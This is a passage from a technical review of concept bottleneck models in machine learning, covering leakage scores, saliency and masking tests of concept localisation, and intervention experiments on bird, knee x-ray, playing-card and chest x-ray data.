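Mahinpei and colleagues also added a third, unlabelled variable in case it would absorb the missing concept. They concluded that it did not do so consistently, because its AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. That figure is hard to interpret because training does not fix the sign of an unlabelled variable, and an AUC near 0 means that the variable predicts the concept well but with the sign reversed. The wide spread suggests that the variable tracked the missing concept closely in at least some runs. Even with the third variable added, the two labelled variables still predicted the missing concept with AUCs of nearly 0.7.

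### Scores based on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues turned the comparison between a variable and its label into two scores. The concepts-task leakage score measures how much more a variable reveals about the task than its label does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the variable, cᵢ is its label, y is the task label and H(y) is the entropy of y, the uncertainty about y before anything else is known. Dividing by H(y) puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's score is the average over its variables.

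An invented example with eight knees shows the calculation. The task is to say whether arthritis is severe, and the concept is whether a bone spur is present.

| Bone spur label | Severe arthritis | Number of knees | Value of the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 0.95 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0.85 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0.15 |
| No | No | 3 | 0.05 |

Half of the knees have severe arthritis, so H(y) is 1 bit. Among the four knees with a bone spur, three are severe, so the remaining uncertainty is −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.811 bits. It is the same for the four knees without one. The label therefore provides 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits of information about severity. The variable takes a different value in each row, so it fully determines severity and provides 1 bit. Its score is (1 − 0.189)/1 = 0.811. If the model rounded the variable to 0 or 1, the variable would match the label and the score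 would be 0. The leaky variable in the two-coin example scores 1, the maximum, because the label there provides no information about the task.

The interconcept leakage score compares how much two variables reveal about each other with how much their labels do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Some concepts really do go together, and subtracting the second term allows for this.

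Both formulas replace negative differences with 0, because a variable less informative than its label usually reflects a badly learned concept. The scores therefore share a weakness with the test on all ten knee concepts, since a variable can lose some information through errors, gain as much through leakage, and still score 0.

### Models that look identical

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to compare pairs of models that ordinary accuracy does not distinguish. They worked with three synthetic datasets: TabularToy, a variant of the three-number task; dSprites, small images of flat shapes; and 3dshapes, rendered scenes with a solid object in a room. In all three, the concepts fully determine the task label.

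They used an intervention score as a yardstick. They replaced every variable with its true concept label, measured the accuracy of the model's own task predictor, and subtracted it from the accuracy of a fresh predictor of the same design trained on the true labels. A score of 0 means that the model's predictor is as accurate on true concept values as the fresh one.

| Dataset | Variables and λ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
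|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

In the most striking pair, on 3dshapes, both models get essentially every concept and task label right. But replacing all the variables in the second model with the correct values lowers its accuracy from 100% to about 33%, because its predictor had learned to rely on something other than whether each variable was above or below one half.

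The leakage scores were higher for the worse model in all three pairs. Parisini and colleagues also trained 60 or 70 models on each of six versions of the datasets and correlated the leakage scores with the intervention score. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 for concepts-task leakage. They were mostly a little lower for interconcept leakage, which the researchers take as a sign that training favours storing information about the task over storing information about other concepts. The lowest correlation, 0.54, came from a version of TabularToy with strongly correlated concepts and was just short of significant by the usual standard (p = 0.06).

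A perfect correlation would be surprising, because the intervention score is an imperfect measure of leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that a poor score always indicates leakage in these models, but that a good one does not rule it out.

### Four causes, and the effect of λ

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to identify four causes of leakage: too little concept supervision, variables that can hold more information than their labels, an incomplete list of concepts, and a task predictor that is too simple for the task.

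To test the effect of incompleteness, they removed about a third of the concepts from each dataset. This reduced the accuracy of a predictor trained on the true labels of the remaining concepts from 100% to between 66% and 79%. They trained models with the incomplete list at three values of λ on each dataset and compared them with models that had the full list. Leakage was higher with the incomplete list in eight of the nine comparisons. To test the effect of a simple predictor, they kept the predictor linear and added nonlinear terms to the task. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons.

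Raising λ from a low value reduced leakage, as expected, but never to zero. The scores levelled off at a minimum that was higher for logits than for probabilities. This fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that sequential training, the limit of a very large λ, also leaks.

Very high values of λ brought new problems. On TabularToy with λ at 10 or above, only three in five training runs reached a task accuracy over 90%. On 3dshapes, leakage in the models that used probabilities rose again to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues attribute both problems to supervision so strong that it interferes with learning the task. A designer therefore has to search for a range of λ that works, using the leakage scores as a guide.

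Raising λ had a different effect in experiments with concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number and pass the vectors to the task predictor. Each vector became more informative about its own concept, but also about the other concepts. Training supervises only a probability computed from the vectors, so the vectors can hold much other information.

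### Measuring leakage when the labels are known

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* proposes a different quantity. It asks how much the variables add to a prediction of the task when the true concept labels are already available:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c is the full set of labels and ĉ is the full set of variables. To estimate the two terms, the researchers train one classifier to predict the task from the labels alone and another to predict it from the labels and the variables, then compare their losses. In the eight-knee example, the labels leave 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the task and the variable removes all of it, so the measure equals 0.811 bits, the same as the concepts-task score.

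The two approaches can disagree, though. Suppose two signs each match the severity of arthritis in 75% of knees, independently of each other once severity is known, and only one of them has labels. If the variable named after the labelled sign tracks the other sign instead, it reveals exactly as much about severity as its label does. Its concepts-task score is 0. But the variable and the label together predict severity better than the label alone, and the conditional measure comes out at 0.14 bits. (Concept accuracy would also reveal this swap, since the two signs agree in only 62.5% of knees.)

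If the labels fully determine the task, however, H(y | c) is 0 and the variables can't add any information about y. The conditional measure is then 0 for every model, however badly its variables have mixed up the concepts. This is true of the three datasets of Parisini and colleagues, so the measure would be 0 for both 3dshapes models, including the one whose accuracy collapses to 33%. The measure detects information from outside the list of concepts, but not information that has moved from one named concept to another.

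The measure is also hard to estimate. The researchers tested it on synthetic data in which they controlled how much of the input leaked. Across 30 levels of leakage and several dataset sizes, the estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount, but they depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates because of errors in the two classifiers, although the true quantity cannot be negative. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, the estimates fell as λ rose, in agreement with Parisini and colleagues.

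Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, had already defined leakage by the same formula, and their method of estimating it also shows where it occurs. They train a decision tree on the true yes-or-no labels to sort the examples into groups, then check whether splitting any group further by the encoder's probabilities improves task prediction. Since the labels offered no further useful split, any improvement comes from additional information in the probabilities, and its size measures the leakage.

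### Whether hard variables leak

Papers appear to disagree on whether rounding a variable to 0 or 1 stops leakage. Lockhart and colleagues call leakage "solely a symptom of the use of soft concept labels". Parisini and colleagues, along with Ragkousis and Parbhoo, treat independently trained hard models as free of it. But *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* say that hard models also leak, and both cite Mahinpei and colleagues.

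The cited experiment used concepts with no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and drew random planes through the space of possible pixel values. Each concept recorded which side of one plane an image fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft values |
|---|---|---|
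| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Getting 78% from meaningless yes-or-no answers does not require leakage. A hundred facts about where an image lies pin down its position fairly well, and all of those facts are in the labels, so anyone who had the true labels could make the same predictions. The hard values therefore do not leak in the sense used here, even though they carry more information than people might expect. The soft values do leak, and the gap between the two columns shows how much this helps the predictor.

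Lockhart and colleagues tested hard variables on data with no 3s or 4s, so the labels carried no information. Every rounded output was presumably "no", and a constant value cannot carry information either. They also ran the test with all ten digits, and the hard variables reached 59.6% accuracy. This is above chance, but it is about what variables carrying only the information in their labels should give. About a fifth of the images are 3s or 4s, whose parity the concepts determine, and guessing on the rest gets another 40% of all images right, for a total of 60%.

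The disagreement is therefore mostly about what "leakage" means. A long list of hard variables can leak if the word means information that people did not intend the variables to carry. If it means information beyond the labels, neither experiment found any in hard variables, and neither did Parisini and colleagues, whose scores for hard models stayed close to zero on all six versions of their datasets.

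The possibility raised earlier, that a hard variable leaks information through the direction of its mistakes, remains largely untested. The hard models of Parisini and colleagues were poorly suited to testing it, because independent training does not reward the encoder for mistakes that carry extra information, and synthetic images are easy enough that it probably made few mistakes of any kind. Jointly training a hard model on difficult images would be a better test.

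### Agreement between training runs

If leaked information is an arbitrary code shared only by an encoder and its task predictor, two separately trained models should use different codes. One researcher tested this on the bird photographs by swapping parts between models.

The experiments used each photograph's own labels, whereas Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same labels. Using individual labels makes the task much harder and leaves more room for leakage. Joint models identified the species in about 70% of test photographs, compared with about 40% for sequential models, so much of the joint models' accuracy depended on information the species loss had added to the variables.

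The researcher trained two joint models from the same pretrained image network, with different random starting values in the layers that compute the concepts and the species. Throughout training, the second model's task predictor was almost as accurate with the first model's variables as with its own. Accuracy hardly changed when the researcher began to feed each predictor variables from both encoders at random. The two models had learned to add the same extra information to their variables in much the same way.

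The agreement weakened as the models became less alike. It fell somewhat when only one of them used dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, and it fell steadily as the difference between their values of λ grew. It disappeared when the researcher trained entire networks from random starting values, but those networks were also much less accurate, which confounds the comparison. Shared pretraining probably explains most of the agreement.

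The codes differed even in the closest pairs. A small classifier could tell which of two models had produced a set of variables 82% of the time without dropout and 98% of the time with it.

Another result suggests that the extra information was hardly a code. The researcher gave a joint model's variables to a sequential model's task predictor, which had never received such variables before. It identified species better from these than from the variables it had trained on. The joint encoders must therefore have partly kept the relation between concepts and species that this predictor had learned, while changing when each concept switched on. For example, an encoder that recognises a species could raise the values of all the features typical of it, including those hidden in the photograph.

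The largest changes were in variables for features that are nearly always absent or nearly always present. Such a feature has the same value for most birds, which leaves more of the variable's range free to carry other information.

These experiments cover one dataset, and the researcher presented them as work in progress, but they are evidence against using agreement between models as a test of meaning. Two models with the same pretraining can use a variable named "spotted wing" in nearly the same way even when neither use matches what an annotator would call a spotted wing.

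## Tests of which part of the input a variable responds to

Leakage scores don't use the image, so they can fail to detect that a "leg colour" variable responds to plumage. To detect this form of drift, researchers have to find out which pixels the variable depends on.

### What a saliency map computes

A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on one output, here one bottleneck variable. The simplest score is the gradient, ∂ĉⱼ/∂xₚ, or how fast variable j changes as pixel p gets slightly brighter.

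The gradient can mislead when the variable is already close to 0 or 1, because no small change then matters much, even in the pixels that settled the answer. A method called integrated gradients starts instead from a baseline image x′, such as random noise, and moves in small steps to the real image x. The score of pixel p is

(xₚ − x′ₚ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ĉⱼ(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xₚ dt,

and the scores of all pixels add up to the total change in the variable. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing its value among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it has shared out the whole amount among the pixels.

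### Wings, legs and foreheads

Margeloiu and colleagues applied the first three methods to the bird model. For "wing pattern", they averaged separate maps for solid, spotted and striped wings, and the resulting maps covered the entire bird. The "leg colour" maps missed the leg under all three methods. The models had predicted the concept correctly in the photographs used for the wing maps, so the encoder was using the wrong parts of the image to reach the correct answer.

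The wing maps, like the leg maps, looked much the same under joint and independent training, so this form of drift does not require end-to-end training.

A few maps of a few birds are weak evidence, but two later papers measured the effect. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) used layer-wise relevance propagation on independent, sequential and joint models. Relevance again spread over the whole bird, often with a peak at the eyes. In the independent model, the highest-scoring pixel was on average about 100 pixels from the body part named in the concept, in images 299 pixels wide.

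Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, drew a box 90 pixels wide around the peak of each map and counted how often the right body part fell inside. For ordinary concept bottleneck models built on eight image networks, it did so 11.7% to 26.2% of the time. The same models identified the species 77% to 82% of the time.

### One set of labels for every bird of a species

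If the species loss is not needed, information about the species must be able to reach the encoder another way. In the bird data it arrives through the concept labels, which Koh and colleagues made the same for every bird of a species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". Researchers call these labels class-level. Labels that describe each image separately, as the original bird annotations do, are called image-level or instance-level.

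Under class-level labels, the species determines all 112 concept labels. An encoder that recognises a crow by any means can therefore predict the labels for its wings, legs and bill from the species alone, and score 100% concept accuracy without using any of those parts of the image. An encoder that uses only the leg to predict leg colour will do worse, because the label gives the colour even though the leg may be hidden behind a branch. Male and female mallards look quite different, as Furby and colleagues point out, yet they share one set of labels, so an encoder that predicted only what was visible would lose accuracy on one sex or the other.

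In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the bird dataset's class-level labels with the labels annotators gave individual photographs. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. In roughly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a feature that the class-level label marks as absent. Koh and colleagues' models agree with the class-level labels about 97% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that accuracy so far above 82% is only possible if the encoder uses cues to the species. Annotator mistakes could explain some of the gap, since a single crowd worker labelled each photograph and a good encoder would not repeat that worker's mistakes. But mistakes would have to account for most of the 18% disagreement to explain the whole gap, and agreement rises only to about 84% when the annotator was certain.

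The knee x-rays have image-level labels, so this particular shortcut is not available there.

### Playing cards and chest x-rays

In bird photographs, the labels are shared, some are wrong, and many features nearly always occur together. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) separates some of these problems by using images of playing cards. Each image shows three cards, the concepts are the individual cards (such as "four of clubs"), and the task is to name the poker hand. Every card labelled as present is visible, so the labels contain no errors.

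In one version of the data, the researchers drew the three cards at random from the full pack. In another, they balanced the types of hand, which made some cards appear together more often. Both versions had image-level labels. For most concepts, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance fell on the correct card. In a network of the same design trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give.

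A third version used class-level labels, with only eleven cards and one fixed set of three cards for each of six hands. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but for most concepts the relevance no longer fell mainly on the right card. This was unavoidable for some cards. The two and four of hearts appear only in the straight flush, so they always appear together, and the encoder could not learn from the training data which label belongs to which card.

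The encoder located the four of clubs and the four of spades. Each appears in two hands, and no other card appears in exactly the same two. Furby and colleagues conclude that variety in which concepts occur together matters more than whether labels are class-level or image-level. But the encoder did not clearly locate four other cards that also appear in a unique combination of hands, perhaps because recognising the whole hand worked just as well.

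The variable for the four of clubs also shows that a variable can respond to the right part of the input and still leak information about other cards. It could accurately predict the presence of the six and nine of diamonds, which never appear in the same hand.

The results on chest x-rays were less clear. The dataset, CheXpert, has 224,316 images, and Furby and colleagues used 13 observations, such as "fracture" and "support devices", as concepts. A program had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present. They compared the saliency maps with outlines drawn by two radiologists. With image-level labels, the maps differed between concepts and many fell at least partly inside the right outline, under both joint and separate training. When the researchers kept only images with the most common sets of findings, to imitate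 class-level labels, the maps highlighted much the same region for every concept.

Even with image-level labels, the average share of relevance inside the outline was below 40% for every concept. The imitation class-level models scored better on some concepts, including "lung opacity". Furby and colleagues explain that a model that always relies on the same part of the lung will score well on whichever concept is found there. The class-level models also trained on far fewer images, in one case only 636, which further weakens the comparison.

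### Swapping encoders between models

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) measured misalignment by swapping parts between models, as in the bird experiments described earlier, instead of looking at image regions. They trained five joint models from different random starts, then paired each model's encoder with the task predictors of the other four.

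On the birds, with λ = 1, accuracy was 70.7% before swapping and 70.2% after. The variables agreed with the concept labels 95.7% of the time, and none of the 112 failed the researchers' reliability test. The researchers then used synthetic images of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes, to test the effect of weakening concept supervision.

| λ | Accuracy with own predictor | Accuracy after swapping | Agreement with concept labels |
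|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Chance accuracy is 20% for the classes and about 50% for the concepts. At low λ, the models still predict the class almost perfectly, but the variables they use have almost no remaining connection to the concepts they are named after.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude from agreement between models that concept detection on the birds is mostly reliable. As the earlier swaps showed, such agreement is weak evidence of meaning. Five encoders that all identified the species and predicted its usual features would also be interchangeable. Their concept labels seem to have been class-level, because a task predictor given the true labels identified the species 99.5% of the time. With image-level labels, the best predictor that Saralajew and colleagues trained was correct 37.5% of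 the time.

In one of the paper's examples, the encoders appear to respond to the bird's species. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five encoders gave "grey legs" probabilities of about 0.02, 0.58, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. For "all-purpose bill" they gave 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.93. Legs and bills are separate parts of the bird, yet the encoders split the same way on both. This would happen if they were classifying the bird as different species, though a single photograph isn't enough to show that they were.

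### Changing the image instead of mapping it

All the saliency evidence depends on maps that may themselves be wrong, as Margeloiu and colleagues concede. The methods disagreed in the 2023 bird experiments, where the peaks from integrated gradients were about a third further from the correct body part than those from the other two methods.

The results on playing cards partly answer this objection. Furby and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to both the birds and the cards, using networks of the same family, and on the cards it usually highlighted the correct part of the image. The method can therefore produce a localised map when a variable depends on a particular part of the image. A stronger answer, which needs no map, is to change the relevant part of the image and see whether the variable changes.

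The easiest test is to remove the part of the image that a concept describes and see whether its variable changes. In one example, Huang and colleagues removed a bird's head, and the model's probability for "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested this systematically in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by blacking out body parts. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour after they masked the tail. On average, hiding the part that a concept describes changed its variable by 0.113, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The gap was wider on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls, at 0.144 against 0.095.

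Other designs do no better on the bird images. Saralajew and colleagues blurred body parts in images given to a vector-based concept embedding model. The displayed probability for the concept fell by 0.034, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area, although the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. In a similar test in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), models trained without human concept labels kept 87% to 90% of a concept's score after its region was deleted, according to Saralajew and colleagues.

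Images with a part blacked out are unlike anything in the training data, so a variable's reaction to them is hard to interpret. A variable that barely reacts is more informative, because it cannot have depended much on the missing part.

In another experiment, Saralajew and colleagues used neither maps nor deletions. They built an encoder that computes each variable from the single 33-by-33-pixel patch of the image that gives the highest score, so they could read off exactly which patch had produced it. They trained this encoder on concept labels alone and varied only whether the labels were class-level or image-level. With class-level labels, the chosen patch was near the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the encoder was using the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail. With image-level labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. This is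 the clearest evidence that class-level labels cause the problem, though localization remained poor for tails (8%) and legs (4%) even with image-level labels.

The same design shows that end-to-end training can worsen the problem, although the problem can occur without it. When the researchers added the species loss under class-level labels, concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, while a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the species from the variables rose from 43% to 55%.

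The most direct test is to change one feature in an image and leave the rest alone. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, used an image generator to make 38,400 bird pictures of this kind, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An encoder that responds to the crown should register it as yellow. In their example, the model instead output exactly the concept values of an ordinary blue jay.

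The table shows how often models detected the new feature and how often they correctly reported that the old one was gone. The last column is the average of the two. A model that ignored the altered features and answered "yes" at some fixed rate would average 50%, while one that identified the species and answered from its usual features would average close to 0%.

| Labels and training | New feature detected | Old feature reported absent | Average |
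|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level, independent | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46% |
| Class-level, joint | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44% |
| Image-level, independent | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53% |
| Image-level, joint | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95% |

The class-level models had concept accuracies of about 97% on ordinary test photographs. The gap seems too large to be explained by other ways generated pictures may confuse a network, or by people having the easier job of choosing from a list of options. Independent training again failed almost as badly as joint training.

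Image-level labels helped much less here than they did with the cards. They made the models more likely to report a feature absent, whether or not it was, and raised the average by only a few points. This is probably because the cards could appear in any combination, while a blue jay in the bird photographs always has a blue crown, and more careful labeling can't change that. Raman and colleagues found that training on more combinations of concepts made a variable's values more consistent across images with the same label. However, their models trained on fewer combinations also had fewer training images, so variety may not account for all of the improvement.

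## Tests that overwrite a variable and watch the output

Overwriting a bottleneck variable tests the task predictor, whereas changing the image tests what the encoder responds to. Researchers usually set the variable to its true concept label and check whether the final prediction improves.

### What a correction can reveal

Suppose the task predictor uses the variable "bone spur present" as its name suggests. When the encoder misses a bone spur, overwriting the variable with the correct value should, on average, bring the predicted grade closer to the radiologist's. If correcting the variables makes predictions worse, the predictor was probably relying on information in them other than the named concepts.

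The two-coin example shows how this happens. The leaky variable carried the hidden bit, h, in its distance from the ends of the scale. It was 0.99 or 0.01 when h = 1, and 0.90 or 0.10 when h = 0. Overwriting the variable with the true value of the labelled coin, c, sets it to exactly 1 or 0. Both values are within 0.05 of an end, so the predictor outputs h = 1 every time, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The encoder had made no mistakes about c, so the corrections only erased the hidden bit.

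The test reveals much less about the encoder. In a plain bottleneck model, overwriting every variable removes the encoder's output from the calculation, so the prediction is f(c). An encoder that computes "leg colour" from plumage would therefore pass. Overwriting its output with the true leg colour will improve the prediction as long as the predictor uses that variable as leg colour, whatever features the encoder used.

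### Correcting knees and birds

Koh and colleagues ran these tests on both of their datasets. The table gives the errors before any correction.

| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

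The knee figures are root mean square errors. Errors in the grade are in points on a scale from 0 to 3, and errors in the concepts are in standard deviations. An ordinary network has no concept variables, so the researchers measured its concept errors by training linear models afterwards to predict the concepts from its inner layers.

The three training schemes differed when the researchers corrected the variables. Their concept errors are nearly the same, so joint training looks harmless by that measure.

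For the knees, they corrected each of the ten concepts on its own in a validation set, ranked them by how much the grade prediction improved, and then corrected the test knees in that order. Two corrections cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, although it had been slightly worse than the others with none corrected. Its predictor had been trained on the radiologists' labels, which are what a correction supplies, while true labels differed more from the inputs the other two had been trained on. This mismatch alone can make corrections help less, even without leakage.

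The result was worse for a joint model trained on the knees with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, where replacing the variables with the true concepts slightly increased the error. The true concepts contain plenty of information about the grade, since a predictor trained on all ten reached an error of 0.16 in the earlier experiments. This model's predictor could not use them because its variables had come to mean something else.

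When Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's three-layer task predictor with a linear one, corrections helped less, even though accuracy before correction was about the same. This also happened under independent training, where the predictor had learned from true labels, so a weak response to correction can come from the form of the predictor. The reason is unclear, but the grade may depend on combinations of findings that a linear predictor cannot represent, which would matter more once the encoder's errors are gone.

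The predictors in the sequential and joint bird models receive logits, and no finite logit stands for a certain "yes". The researchers therefore set each variable to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no".

The meaning of those percentiles depends on how common the concept is. A concept had to be present in at least 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of photographs, to make the list. For a concept at that minimum, the 95th percentile falls roughly where the "no" values end and the "yes" values begin, even if the encoder separates them perfectly. A person who confirms that the feature is present would then replace a confident "yes" with a very doubtful one. For a concept present in half the photographs, the same rule gives an unusually confident "yes". So a correction can change the prediction even when the encoder was already right.

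Koh and colleagues suspected that this step partly explained why corrections helped their joint and sequential bird models less than the independent one. They trained another joint model whose predictor received probabilities, which a person can set directly to 0 or 1. Corrections worked better, but the species error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. This result supports their suspicion but doesn't settle it, because Parisini and colleagues later found that models using logits also leak more.

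### When the test procedure does the harm

In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found a case in which the intervention procedure alone caused errors. They selected bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. But the species error rose with each round of corrections, to more than seven times its starting value.

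The cause was a convention for hidden body parts, which Koh and colleagues had also used. If a bird's wing is not visible in the photograph, the procedure sets every concept about the wing to 0. For a black tern with its wings out of view, this erases "black wings", which the model had inferred correctly. The error disappeared when the researchers dropped this convention.

Good results on the bird data also need careful interpretation. Correcting every concept reduced the species error to zero, but each species has its own fixed set of concept labels, so correcting them all effectively tells the predictor the species. Most black terns in the data have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues show that, for those few, the model could identify the species when the underparts variable was set to black, the majority value, but could get it wrong when the variable was set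 to white, matching the photograph.

The researchers also tested models on SkinCon, a set of skin images with concept labels from medical experts. Corrections raised the average error of the sequential and joint models, whichever concepts the researchers corrected first. They suggest that the list of concepts was too limited and that the predictors had been using leaked information, which the corrections removed. An incomplete list also limits what corrections can achieve. On synthetic data with half of the relevant concepts missing, the error was still about 13% after all available corrections, compared with zero when none was missing.

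The order of corrections strongly affects how well a model appears to respond to them. On the bird data, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when the researchers started with the concepts the encoder was least sure of. So two models are comparable only if both are corrected in the same way.

For their own experiments, Parisini and colleagues give the rule that a poor intervention result always indicates leakage, while a good one does not exclude it. A good result generally does not exclude leakage, but these results show that whether a poor one indicates it depends on how the test is done. Parisini and colleagues avoided the problem in the bird photographs by replacing every variable at once, in synthetic data without hidden body parts. Elsewhere, a poor result is evidence of leakage only after someone has ruled out badly chosen values and mistaken labels.

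### The case for benign leakage

Most researchers expect leakage to make interventions less reliable. Almudévar and colleagues write that it reduces both interpretability and the ability to intervene, and Havasi and colleagues say much the same of predictors trained on the encoder's probabilities. Sinha and Zhang list unpredictable interventions among the five main limitations of concept-based models. The usual explanation, set out in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) and illustrated by the coins, is that a human edit leaves only the intended information in the variable.

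Espinosa Zarlenga disputes this view and holds that incomplete concepts make some leakage necessary. On this account, leakage is "benign" if a correction leaves the leaked information intact and the predictor still responds to the named concepts.

The main example is a hybrid model, whose bottleneck contains extra units with no names or labels alongside the named variables. These units can carry any information that helps the task, and correcting a named variable does not change them. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this information as leakage, using the word more broadly than those who apply it only to information hidden inside a named variable. Part of the disagreement comes from this difference, because the usual objection is about information that a correction erases, and a correction leaves the information in the extra units intact.

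The definition of benign leakage divides each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction overwrites, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. It then sets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means "every concept except i". Sufficiency requires the remainders to contain all the information about the task that is in the input but not in the labels. Localization requires the part that a correction overwrites to contribute as much to the task as the true label would.

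Suppose the task in the two-coin example is to name both coins. If the named variable holds c and a free unit holds h, sufficiency and localization are both met. If the free unit holds both coins, sufficiency is still met, but localization fails because the named variable adds no information. The predictor can then ignore the named variable, and correcting it may have no effect.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss to joint training. For each training example, the procedure overwrites every named variable with its true label, leaves the free units as they are, and measures the task loss:

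L_int = E[L_Y(f(c, r), y)]

Here r is the content of the free units and E is the average over the data. A separate weight, λ_int, sets how much this loss counts. The loss is low only if the predictor works well when true labels appear in the named positions.

If L_Y is cross-entropy and the predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value L_int can reach is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the task that remains given the labels and the free units. This equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training cannot change H(Y | C), so minimising L_int maximises I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires.

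The proof assumes localization and does not show that training will produce it. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the position where its true label appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In one experiment, an ordinary network was trained with L_int but no concept loss, and 22 of its units were overwritten with concept labels during training. Correcting those units then improved the network's predictions. Even without corrections, the units predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of about 81%, although no loss had compared them directly with the labels.

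The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. It compared the hybrid model, which had 22 named variables and 500 free units, with an independently trained model that had the same 22 concepts and no free units.

| Measure | Independent model | Hybrid model with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Concept AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |
| Species accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |

The hybrid model was far more accurate and predicted concepts almost as well. Correcting its concepts raised its accuracy further, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Corrections hardly changed the accuracy of hybrid models of this size trained without L_int.

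Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two models used the concepts by listing, for each species, the five bottleneck units with the largest weights in each model's linear task predictor. On average, the two lists had 4.31 units in common. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, while a hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent one. Even with 500 free units available, the hybrid model trained with L_int gave its largest weights mostly to the named concepts that the independent model relied on.

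These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful interventions, but they do not show that leakage inside the named variables is safe. Another of the paper's tests used animal pictures, only 9 of 85 concepts, and joint models without free units, which had to store any extra information in the named variables. With L_int, these models were more accurate than independent models before correction, but their accuracy dropped when corrections began, as the usual view predicts.

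### Correcting some variables and not others

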